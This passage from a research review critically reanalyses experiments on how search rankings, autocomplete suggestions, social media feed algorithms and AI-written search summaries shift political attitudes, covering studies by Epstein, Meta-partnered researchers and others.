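The gap grows with the bias, as the manipulation effect would predict. At the extreme level, it is about 11% of the scale, roughly half the share Epstein and Li found, with a p-value of 0.01 and an interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.2 points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison was not planned and the team had set a threshold of 0.006 for its nine main tests. The gap's increase from the least to the most biased lists is also only about 1.8 standard errors. Still, the table undermines the common reading of this study as proof that slanted rankings have no effect.

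### People who have already made up their minds

Later studies recruited people with firmer opinions. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023), Wu, Draws and colleagues studied 203 people with strong views on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. About half saw a list whose first four results contradicted their opinion, and the rest saw four neutral results first. The researchers let everyone type their own queries and warned them that the results might be biased.

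The two lists changed attitudes by almost the same amount (p = 0.91). This exploratory analysis again used absolute change, which ignores direction, but that matters much less here because someone who starts at the end of a seven-point scale can only move toward the other side. The published figures imply that the biased list moved people at most about 0.3 points more than the neutral one. This is better evidence against a sizeable short-term effect on people with firm views than the study by Draws and colleagues is for people with mild views.

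Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in labels marking each result as against, neutral or in favour. They measured how varied people's clicks were with the Shannon index, which is 0 when all clicks go to one kind of result and about 1.1 when they are spread evenly over all three. Labels made clicks more varied. The increase was largest on the neutral-first page, from 0.24 to 0.55, because people without labels had mostly clicked neutral results there. On the slanted page, even adding highlighted words to explain each label raised the index only from about 0.52 to 0.64. The labels came from a language model that made a fair number of mistakes in testing, but the researchers showed participants only results it had classified correctly, so labels on a real search engine would be less reliable.

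*Navigating the Thin Line* (Cau and Tintarev, 2024) was a follow-up study of 257 people with strong opinions, who were shown 40 search results over four pages. Lists slanted against a person's view shifted clicks toward opposing pages, so even people with firm opinions tend to open results near the top. However, 49 participants clicked nothing, and about two thirds of them had received the more slanted list. Some may have left because they disliked what they saw, which would limit the influence of such rankings.

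The effect of labels on the variety of clicks passed the study's strict threshold only after the researchers removed these 49 people. Removing them has the same flaw as Epstein and Robertson's removal of "oppositional" voters in India, because it selects participants by what they did after the treatment. The paper's results are about clicks, so it doesn't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

Wang and Liu (2024) ran the largest of these studies, *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*. Their 1,321 participants already leaned one way on a topic such as homework or school uniforms, and each ran three searches in a row. Depending on the group, one or two of the searches returned lists slanted toward the participant's own view, lists designed to counter it, or one of each. Another group saw only balanced lists. The slant strongly affected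 what people read. In the first search, 93% of those with a balanced list clicked on pages from both sides, compared with 27% of those whose first six results all agreed with them.

Neither the number of slanted searches nor their place in the session significantly affected how participants' attitudes changed, whether Wang and Liu measured the total change or its direction. The timing of the slanted search seemed to matter only among participants who rated themselves as less open to opposing views. Those groups had between 19 and 46 people each and came from splitting the sample by several traits, so the result needs a new test.

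The study is less decisive than its size suggests. Participants had to open at least three results per search but spent only about 11 to 15 seconds on each, hardly enough time to absorb an argument. Many also began near the top of the scale, which left little room for a favourable list to strengthen their view. On average they ended 0.8 points less extreme than they began, and nearly all of that change came after the first search. Some of it may have occurred because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time.

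By contrast, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, claims that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause increasingly large shifts. Both findings could be right if repetition affects undecided people but not those with settled views. Still, Wang and Liu's results don't support estimating a campaign's effect by multiplying the effect of one search by the number of searches.

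### Order or exposure

Most of the evidence suggests that rankings change opinions by determining what people read. In Draws and colleagues' study, people who clicked a larger share of supporting pages moved further toward the supporting side, with a correlation of 0.34. Given the spread of clicks and attitudes in the paper, this implies a difference of about 1.3 scale points between reading only supporting pages and reading only opposing ones. The extreme lists changed the share of clicks on supporting pages by 42 percentage points, from 32% to 74%. Exposure alone would therefore predict a gap of about 0.42 × 1.3 = 0.55 points, close to the 0.67 observed.

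This calculation is only a consistency check, because people chose their own clicks, and someone who was warming to zoos might have opened more pages supporting them. Draws and colleagues found no sign that prior opinions guided clicks, but their participants started with only mild opinions. Among the 77 people who had read equally from both sides, they found no difference between those who saw supporting lists and those who saw opposing lists. An exposure effect would produce this result, but the group is too small to rule out a modest order effect, and people who read evenly from a slanted list may be unusually careful.

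*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports a similar result. Participants stated an opinion and then saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order. The bias of the list helped predict their final opinion only when they had clicked through to an article. Here too, participants chose whether to click, so the comparison between those who clicked and those who didn't isn't randomised.

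The exposure explanation also fits the large effects in Epstein's experiments. Participants who saw ordinary results in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* opened 4.25 pages on average. In the British experiment, someone who opened four pages from the top of the list would have read only one side, because the other candidate's pages began at number sixteen. Epstein and colleagues are right that the effect works largely through the order of results, in the sense that order determines what people open, but their experiments do not show that people give extra weight to a page because of its rank.

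Epstein and Li suggest that people learn to trust high-ranking results because most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top. That habit would explain why people open those results. It could also make them believe what they find there, but this remains largely untested.

Other differences between the studies explain less. Familiarity may weaken the effect, since manipulation power was lowest (17.8%) for sexual orientation, where participants rated their knowledge of the arguments at 7.3 out of 10. But that effect is still substantial, and three topics are too few to establish a trend. Firm opinions plausibly explain the null results of Wu and colleagues and of Wang and Liu, but not that of Draws and colleagues, whose participants had mild views. The most likely explanation for that result is the outcome measure, together with a page that made opposing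 views easy to find.

Epstein's group asks people to choose between two answers, which can also make a small change look large. Someone who is nearly evenly split between the two needs only a slight push to switch, and VMP counts that switch as a full vote. This cannot fully explain the results, because ratings on the 11-point scales also shifted substantially.

If exposure is the mechanism, the failure to find a separate order effect is not very reassuring. Epstein and colleagues cite 2017 industry figures in which the first three results received 62% of clicks and the first page 89%. A search engine that fills its first page with one side would control most of what people read from that search, even if rank did not also affect how they judged it. A balanced first page would remove much of the danger, whatever the order of its results.

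Real users also choose what to type, while most of these experiments fixed the query or gave the same results for every choice. *Search Engine Results and Confirmation Bias* (Price, 2025) reports on 21 studies by Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky, with 9,906 participants, that examined this choice using tools including Google and ChatGPT. Leung and Urminsky link people's beliefs both to their own biased searches and to how narrowly the tools optimise results, and conclude that broader searches help people update their beliefs. In ordinary life, users may therefore cause some of the one-sided reading that ranking experiments create by design.

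### An experiment that would separate them

A direct test would have to control what people read. Researchers could give everyone eight pages on an issue and randomly vary the mix, with six for one side and two for the other, the reverse, or four for each. They would separately randomise which side came first and show each page's rank. If only exposure matters, opinions should depend on the mix but not the order. If people give extra weight to highly ranked pages, the order should shift opinions even among those who read four pages from each side.

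Another group would search a slanted list freely, as in the existing studies. The researchers could check whether these participants' opinions shifted as much as their reading predicted. To settle the other disagreements, they would recruit people with both weak and firm opinions, include familiar and unfamiliar issues, and record both the signed change in opinion on a scale and a forced choice. They would also measure opinions again some weeks later, since all of these studies measured them during or right after the search.

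Such an experiment would need far more people than most earlier ones. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance threshold, requires about 2 × (2.8 / d)² people per group. Detecting an order effect of 0.1 SD would therefore take 1,568 people per group, or more than 3,100 people who read four pages from each side. Draws and colleagues had 364 participants in total, a sample planned to detect only a medium-sized effect.

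## Changing feed rankings on real platforms

Most of the search experiments lasted minutes and used mock search engines. Experiments on social media feeds change what people see on their own accounts for a week to six months. A ranking algorithm usually picks and orders the posts in a Facebook, Instagram or X feed, largely by predicting which ones the user will click, like or reply to. Their order could nudge opinions much as the order of search results does. The large trials of 2020 detected no change in political attitudes, but several newer ones have found small shifts.

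### How a feed experiment works

Researchers survey users' opinions, then randomly assign some to keep their usual feed and others to a feed ranked by a new rule, such as newest posts first. Everyone answers the survey again days or months later. Many of these studies measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Participants typically rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

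When a platform cooperates, its engineers can change the ranking on the company's servers, and its logs record which posts each participant saw. But the company decides who gets this access. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes such partnerships as rare and highly selective.

Researchers outside a platform can run these experiments with a browser extension, a small program that participants install on their computers. It intercepts posts before they appear, sends them to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order. This doesn't require the platform's permission, but it misses whatever people read in phone apps. Martin Saveski, who helped develop one of these extensions, told Makin in *Depolarization Depot* that a version for apps would be "technically more difficult".

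### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a series of experiments around the 2020 American election. In one, Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, Meta could not block publication, and the academics took no pay from the company.

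Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December. These volunteers engaged less with the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the team detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Another experiment removed reshares, the posts that users pass on from other accounts. Reshares amplified political news, but removing them did not change political attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess.

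Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the common fear that social media traps people in echo chambers. A Facebook classifier estimated each user's political leaning. For half of the participants, the team moved down all posts from friends, pages and groups on the same side, including nonpolitical posts. Among the 23,377 people in the final sample, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the comparison group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. On a typical day, the treated group saw 92 such posts instead of 143. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because sources without a clear leaning filled much of the gap.

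None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Seven estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth measure, which combined vote choice with opinions of the candidates, shifted 0.056 SD toward more partisan answers. This is the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures.

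This is strong evidence that a three-month cut in like-minded posts does little to reduce hostility between the parties, but it is much weaker evidence about votes. The team calculated beforehand that the trial could reliably detect changes in vote choice of 1.6 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as a typical campaign's. That threshold is more than twice the average effect of a campaign advertisement in Coppock and colleagues' experiments, and about twelve times Kalla and Broockman's estimate for campaign contact close to a general election.

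### The dispute over emergency changes

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time, which was not its ordinary ranking after the election. In a letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

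The emergency changes matter most for Guess and colleagues' finding that untrustworthy sources had a 40.9% smaller share of Facebook's ranked feed than of the chronological one. Using a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views dropped by about 24% after the election. They argue that these changes may account for a considerable part of the difference between the feeds. If so, the finding is weaker evidence that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from such sources.

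A rough calculation suggests that these changes do not account for all of the difference. If they had cut the untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the trial, then without them the ordinary ranking would still have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78). But the drop began on 3 November, 40 days into the 91-day trial, and allowing for this makes the difference about 32%. These figures are approximate because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and other events after the election may also have affected what people saw.

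The effect on the null result for attitudes is harder to work out. If the emergency ranking was less polarising than the usual one, the trial may have missed a benefit of switching away from the usual one. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking might have produced different results. The like-minded trial ran on the same dates, but both of its groups had a ranked feed, so the changes probably affected both. Its comparison is still valid, but only for an unusual few months.

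Meta has cited the feed study as evidence that its platforms have less political influence than many people assume, according to *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* in Tech Policy Press. Bagchi and colleagues note that the feed study's researchers preregistered their analysis, while platforms do not register even major changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could temporarily improve its feed.

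### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

The best-known browser-extension experiment targeted a much narrower kind of content, hostile political posts on X. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in Science in November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find these posts. The model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile.

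The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. They used their normal feed for three days, then took part in one of two week-long experiments, each with its own comparison group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

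An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that the day after the trial, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did (0.2 to 4.1). People who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did (0.2 to 4.8). About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes a demand effect less likely.

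Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. This comparison makes a small effect sound large, because the national trend has lasted for decades, while the experiment doesn't show whether the shift lasted a month. The intervals also come close to zero. But the result is more convincing because the two experiments moved opinion by similar amounts in opposite directions.

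### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this setting to run an experiment without a browser extension or the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

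Switching it on made people's views more conservative. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21), more than three times the assignment effect that Velez and colleagues found for a covertly persuasive chatbot. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 percentage points (0.8 to 10.2), and the share with a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, fell by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). Party identification and affective polarisation did not change.

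Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. The estimate on the same index was 0.017 SD, and its p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which rules out a shift of 0.12 SD back toward liberal views.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones, 27% more posts from political activists, and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and they still see those accounts' posts if they later return to the chronological feed. To check this, the team compared what participants' chronological feeds would contain at the end of the trial. The feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds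 of people who had never left the chronological setting.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody randomised which feed people used before the trial, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences did not change the results, but the groups may differ in ways the survey did not measure. The evidence on followed accounts is more limited than that on opinions because it covers only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed.

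Seeing more of a view did not always persuade people. The algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%, but the change in opinion seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) gives a possible reason from a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which is that users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more of the same. A feed can therefore be slanted against a user's views without making those views more likely to change.

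### Six months on three platforms

The longest of these trials compared five new ranking rules with the platforms' own. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. One rule favoured posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning. Another also moved insults and outrage down, and a third added articles from reliable news outlets. The last two replaced some political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides.

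Together, the five rules reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own side. The two most effective rules each had an effect of just over 0.04 SD. One added news, and the other moved outrage down and favoured constructive posts. The trial detected no change in support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

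This is modest evidence because the p-value for polarisation was below 0.05, but the strictest correction for the trial's ten main outcomes would require it to be below 0.005. The estimated effects of all five rules were in the same direction, which is encouraging, but the rules shared one comparison group, so an unusual result in that group would have affected all five estimates.

### Why the results differ

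| Platform | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the parties | Other political views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | Newest posts first | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Facebook | Fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X | Fewer hostile posts | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer | – |
| X | More hostile posts | 7 days | Other party 2.5 degrees colder | – |
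| X | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | No detectable change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| X | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Facebook, X, Reddit | Five new rules | 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller | No change in support for violence |

Duration cannot explain this pattern, because a week produced a shift on X while three months produced none on Facebook. The like-minded trial was not too small either. Nyhan and colleagues report that it could detect an effect of 0.019 SD on affective polarisation, less than the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues found.

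The type of content re-ranked probably matters more. Cutting like-minded sources on Facebook removed many harmless posts but hardly any hostile ones, so participants saw only 1.24 fewer uncivil posts a day. Political content made up only about 7% of what the median user saw before the change. Piccardi and colleagues' participants viewed about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile, so a 91% cut removed about 15. That is about twelve times the reduction in the Facebook study, although the two studies define their categories differently.

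The starting feed may explain why the chronological trials found no effect. Most participants had long used an algorithmic feed that influenced whom they followed, and a chronological feed keeps showing them those accounts. Piccardi and colleagues' extension moved hostile posts down even when they came from accounts the user followed, which may be why reducing exposure worked in their trial. This would also fit a 2018 experiment, mentioned by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people left Facebook altogether and became less polarised. But nobody has tested whether followed accounts explain the null results on Facebook, where much of the feed comes from friends.

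Finally, the trials covered different topics. Someone's party is a long-standing part of their identity, while their opinion of a new criminal investigation may still be forming. Gauthier and colleagues found changes only in opinions on policy and current events, so if they had measured only party loyalty and polarisation, they would have found no political effect from X's algorithm. The difference in topics cannot be the whole explanation, since Nyhan and colleagues also asked about policy issues and candidates and found no effect.

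### What a trial on individuals cannot see

All of these experiments randomised individual users, so they measure what happens when one person's feed changes and almost everyone else's stays the same. Nyhan and colleagues' sample was about one in 10,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States. If a participant became less hostile and stopped sharing angry posts, their friends may have become calmer too, but hardly any of those friends were in the study. Changing every user's feed would produce both the direct effect on each person and this spillover from others, but the trial estimates only the direct effect. If friends are in different groups of the same trial, the estimate of the direct effect can also be wrong, because the treatment partly reaches the comparison group.

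Spillovers could make the total effect larger or smaller. Stray and colleagues expect spillovers to strengthen their result, because less polarised users share less polarising content and because politicians and journalists would adapt to a ranking that rewards constructive posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues more generally that people learn from the ranking which messages spread and so gradually change what they post.

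People who post do not always respond as a platform intends. In 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to show more content from friends and family. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that pages then produced more political content, both in total and as a share of their posts. The estimate compares actual posts with a statistical forecast of what pages would have posted without the update. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, especially since 2016 was an election year.

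Researchers could measure spillovers by randomising whole communities of connected users, so that most of a person's friends get the same feed. This requires many communities, and a browser extension would work only if nearly everyone in them installed it. Condom-Tibau and colleagues see an opportunity in open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own ranking systems and offer them to real users. But even there, people would have little reason to change what they post unless a large part of their audience used the new feed.

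## Search suggestions and AI summaries

People scrolling a feed may not be looking for anything in particular, but people searching start with a question, and the search engine can steer them several times before they open a page. Suppose a resident of the town voting on a tram line types "tram". The engine might suggest "tram map" and "tram cost overrun", and the resident may pick one to save typing, even if it changes their question. The chosen words determine which pages the engine lists, and pages about cost overruns are likely to be less favorable to the tram. A summary above the links may then answer the question, so the resident never opens any of them.

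### Negative suggestions attract clicks

Robert Epstein's group has done most of the research on search suggestions and politics. *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (Epstein, 2017) first reported four experiments that measured only clicks. A 2023 preprint, which Epstein attached to his testimony before a US Senate subcommittee, describes those experiments in more detail and adds a fifth, on votes. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the final version in 2024, according to AIBRT, the institute where Epstein works.

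In the first experiment, 609 Americans saw search suggestions for Tim Kaine and Mike Pence, the 2016 vice-presidential candidates. They could click one of four suggestions or type their own search. Each candidate had two lists of suggestions, one with "scandal" where the other had "office". The scandal suggestions received 41.6% of clicks, 5.8 times as many as the office suggestions. Among undecided voters, they received 14.8 times as many. People also preferred negative suggestions about the other party's candidate. Liberals chose the scandal suggestion 53.7% of the time for Pence, the Republican, but 22.4% for Kaine.

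The ratios depend heavily on the comparison word, since few people are curious about a politician's office. A second experiment with 1,126 people placed the scandal suggestion at a random position in the list. The suggestion drew 45.0% of clicks, but only 2.6 times as many as its comparison, and it did best at the top. A third experiment used words that were equally common and equally arousing. The word "suicide" drew 45% of clicks, while a neutral or positive word drew about 10%. This is good evidence that negative words attract attention, but choosing "suicide" over "holiday" is quite different from checking a candidate's record.

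In the fourth experiment, with 302 people, participants chose the negative suggestion 51% of the time from a list of two, 39% from a list of four and 23% from a list of eight. A company that wanted clicks on that suggestion would therefore show two. These results don't support Epstein's conclusion that a list of four gives a company the most control over searches, which he connects to Google showing four on computers between 2010 and 2017. The figure of four comes from a graph that combines these rates with the share of people who clicked any suggestion at all.

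### How 50/50 became 90/10

The best-known claim in this research is that suppressing negative suggestions for one candidate can turn an even split among undecided voters into "more than a 90/10 split". This claim is based on the fifth experiment, in which 340 Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, as in the original ranking study.

Three of the four groups saw one candidate's name in the search bar and had to click one of four suggestions below it. A positive suggestion led to a ranking slanted toward that candidate, and a negative one led to the same ranking in reverse order. The fourth group saw no suggestions and went straight to a slanted ranking. The published percentages and test statistics are enough to work out the vote counts.

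| Suggestions shown | People | Chose the candidate before | Chose the candidate after | VMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 48 (58%) | 67 (81%) | 39.6% |
| Four positive | 91 | 45 (49%) | 67 (74%) | 48.9% |
| Four negative | 82 | 37 (45%) | 22 (27%) | −40.5% |
| Three positive, one negative | 84 | 40 (48%) | 37 (44%) | −7.5% |

No group that started evenly split ended close to 90/10. The preprint gets that figure by adding the VMPs in the first two rows (39.6% + 48.9% = 88.5%) and treating the sum as a winning margin. VMP equals the margin in a group that starts evenly split, but these two margins come from separate groups of people. Neither group saw a negative suggestion, and one saw no suggestions.

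An earlier version, *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018), used a different sum. It reported on 661 people and added the shifts produced by four positive suggestions (35.6%) and four negative ones (43.4%) to get 79.0%. This sum at least has a rationale, because a voter who looks up both candidates might find praise for one and criticism of the other. But nobody in the experiment made both searches, and a voter won over by the first cannot be won over again by the second. If the first search produces the 74/26 split in the table, and the second moves 40.5% of the people who still back the opponent, the result is about 84/16.

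Even that assumes that every suggestion for the opponent is negative. Epstein's group is mainly concerned with a search engine that removes negative suggestions for one candidate but not for the other, and the row with one negative suggestion is closer to that situation. If half of the undecided voters search for the favoured candidate and see four positive suggestions, 74% of them end up supporting that candidate. If the other half search for the opponent and see one negative suggestion among four, 56% of them end up supporting the favoured candidate. The overall split is then about 65/35, which would still be a very large effect.

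The experiment measured two of the steps behind this figure. In the mixed group, 45.2% of clicks went to the single negative suggestion, and people's votes shifted after they read one-sided results. The researchers fixed the step in between by programming negative suggestions to always lead to results favouring the opponent. A real search for a candidate's scandals might return accusations, denials and fact checks together.

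The suggestions had no detectable effect on votes. People who saw four positive suggestions moved toward the candidate by 24 percentage points, and people who went straight to the same results moved by 23. The Search Suggestion Effect, as measured here, is therefore the effect of a slanted ranking that people reach with one extra click. The experiment also has the same weaknesses as the ranking experiments, including an unfamiliar election and an undisguised slant that nearly 40% of participants noticed.

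Epstein and his co-authors estimate that biased suggestions could have moved between 1.48 million and 2 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. They start with 138.8 million voters and assume that 20% were undecided six months before the election, and that 60% to 80% of those used search engines for political information. They then apply an industry figure that people click a suggestion in about 23% of searches, which leaves 3.7 to 5.0 million people, and assume that 40% of them would switch.

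Only the last number comes from the experiment, and it is too high. The preprint attributes it to the group with four positive suggestions, but the net gain in that group was 22 votes among 91 people, or 24%. Correcting it lowers the estimate to between 0.9 and 1.2 million. The other inputs could be wrong in either direction. The 23% is a share of searches, so more than 23% of people may click a suggestion during a campaign, but few of those clicks will concern a candidate. The estimate also assumes that all other influences on voters cancel out.

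### From the query to a changed opinion

Researchers outside Epstein's group have tested the step that he took for granted in his software. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) randomly assigned some participants to see the results of differently worded queries. Scientific American reports that people who saw results for "nuclear energy is good" felt better about nuclear energy than people who saw results for "nuclear energy is bad". People who saw results about the health benefits of caffeine were also more likely to choose a caffeinated drink than those who saw results about its risks. A choice of drink is harder to dismiss as a demand effect than a survey answer, although the stakes are low.

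So a suggestion could plausibly change an opinion by changing the query. But users also slant their own queries. In *Searching for affirmation*, students with opposing views on the legality of abortion used different words to search for the topic. Google returned different results to the two sides, and the difference shrank but persisted when the researchers removed personalisation. Most people seem not to do this on purpose. In a few of Leung and Urminsky's studies, fewer than 10% of participants said they had worded a search to confirm what they believed, according to Tulane University. An experiment that makes everyone click one of four suggestions prevents participants from wording their own queries, so it cannot show how often a suggestion would replace the words a person had in mind.

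The evidence from ordinary use concerns shopping. *How Does Prepopulating Search Bars with Keywords Affect Online Consumer Behavior?* reports a field experiment in which an online shop put keywords in the search bar before customers typed anything. Keywords for popular product categories raised the number of purchases by 10.4% and spending by 8.8%, compared with an estimate for an empty bar. Keywords based on a customer's browsing raised purchases by 21%, but these customers typed fewer searches of their own, which offset the gain. Niche keywords had little effect. Suggestions can thus change what people do on a real website, but people can buy from a suggested category without changing their beliefs.

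### Answer boxes and spoken answers

In 2014 Google began to show boxes with a single answer above its search results. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* cites an analysis of 112 million queries in which such boxes reduced clicks on the first result from 26.0% to 19.6%. Epstein's group ran three experiments with 1,736 Americans to test whether a slanted box could also change how people vote.

The first added a box to results that already favoured the same Australian candidate. VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). People who saw the box opened an average of 3.35 pages, compared with 4.25 for those who didn't. The box may have added little because the slanted results had already swayed most of the people who could be swayed.

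The second experiment therefore placed the box above results that alternated between the candidates. Among the 119 people who saw a box, VMP was 38.6%. The published breakdown implies a net gain of 17 votes, or 14% of those people. Their voting preference moved 0.9 points toward the favoured candidate on an 11-point scale, less than half the shift that slanted results alone had produced in the first experiment. Their ratings of the candidates did not shift significantly toward the favoured one.

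The researchers explain that the box gave people almost no information about the candidates. But it did recommend one, with wording such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". This is an open argument, so the experiment provides little evidence about small nudges. Participants who knew nothing about either politician may have followed the advice when they had to name one. The sample was also small. In the comparison group of 58 people, support for Gillard rose from 41% to 52% without any slant.

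In the third experiment, 1,138 people picked questions from a list of ten and heard answers from Dyslexa, an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The two slanted versions used almost the same sentences with the candidates' names swapped. In one version, for example, Scott Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States while Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. Hearing one answer produced a VMP of more than 40%, and hearing several produced a VMP of more than 65%. In an evenly split group, these figures correspond to net gains of about 20 and 33 percentage points.

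The comparison is clean because the two groups' answers were identical except that the names were exchanged. But this meant the groups heard contradictory claims about policy. Participants knew almost nothing else about the men (average familiarity was 1.1 out of 10), so they had good reason to use what they heard. The experiment shows that people will rely on a voice assistant's factual claims, which matters if those claims are false, but it does not isolate the effect of emphasis or order.

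### A one-sided summary on a balanced page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came much closer to isolating emphasis. They preregistered their experiment and recruited a sample of 2,004 American adults that matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant saw a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral.

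A control group of 396 people saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle of the page. The language model GPT-4o had written it from the headlines and snippets on the same page, with instructions to emphasise only benefits or only harms, so the summary repeated one side of the results without adding facts.

Participants then used six-point scales to rate their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for restrictions. The table gives the shift toward the summary's side, relative to the control group.

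| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points (0.25 SD) | 0.40 points (0.27 SD) |
| Intention to use | 0.15 points (0.09 SD) | 0.35 points (0.21 SD) |
| Policy support | 0.06 points (0.04 SD) | 0.34 points (0.23 SD) |

Xu and colleagues report that summaries affected all three outcomes. This is correct for their main test, which considers both kinds of summary together. When each kind was tested separately, benefit summaries had a clear effect only on attitudes. Their effects on intentions (p = 0.15) and policy support (p = 0.49) could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds was not significant for any outcome, so it would be premature to conclude that warnings persuade better than praise.

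Comparing the benefit and harm summaries best measures the effect of slant. The two groups' attitudes ended up 0.77 points apart, about 15% of the scale's range. Both groups saw an AI summary of the same length, so neither the label nor the extra text can explain the difference.

A summary's position had less effect than its presence. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms. These figures imply a gap between the two sides of about 0.97 points when the summary was at the top and 0.57 when it was in the middle. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. But the team planned the sample to detect differences of 0.20 SD between groups, and most of the estimated effects of position were smaller, so modest effects may have gone undetected.

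Benefit summaries had more influence on people who were less familiar with the topic. Each additional point of familiarity on a six-point scale reduced the summaries' effect on attitudes by 0.19 points and on intentions by 0.20. Familiarity did not clearly change the effect of harm summaries. These results partly fit the ranking experiments, where shifts tended to be smaller for well-known candidates and topics.

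Trust in AI, by contrast, generally strengthened the summaries' effects. Each additional point of trust added 0.25 points to a benefit summary's effect on attitudes and 0.22 to its effect on intentions. For harm summaries, it added about 0.16 points each to the effects on intentions and policy support, but did not strengthen the effect on attitudes. The familiarity and trust results are less certain than the main ones because participants gave these ratings after seeing the page. A surprising summary could have made people feel less familiar with raw milk.

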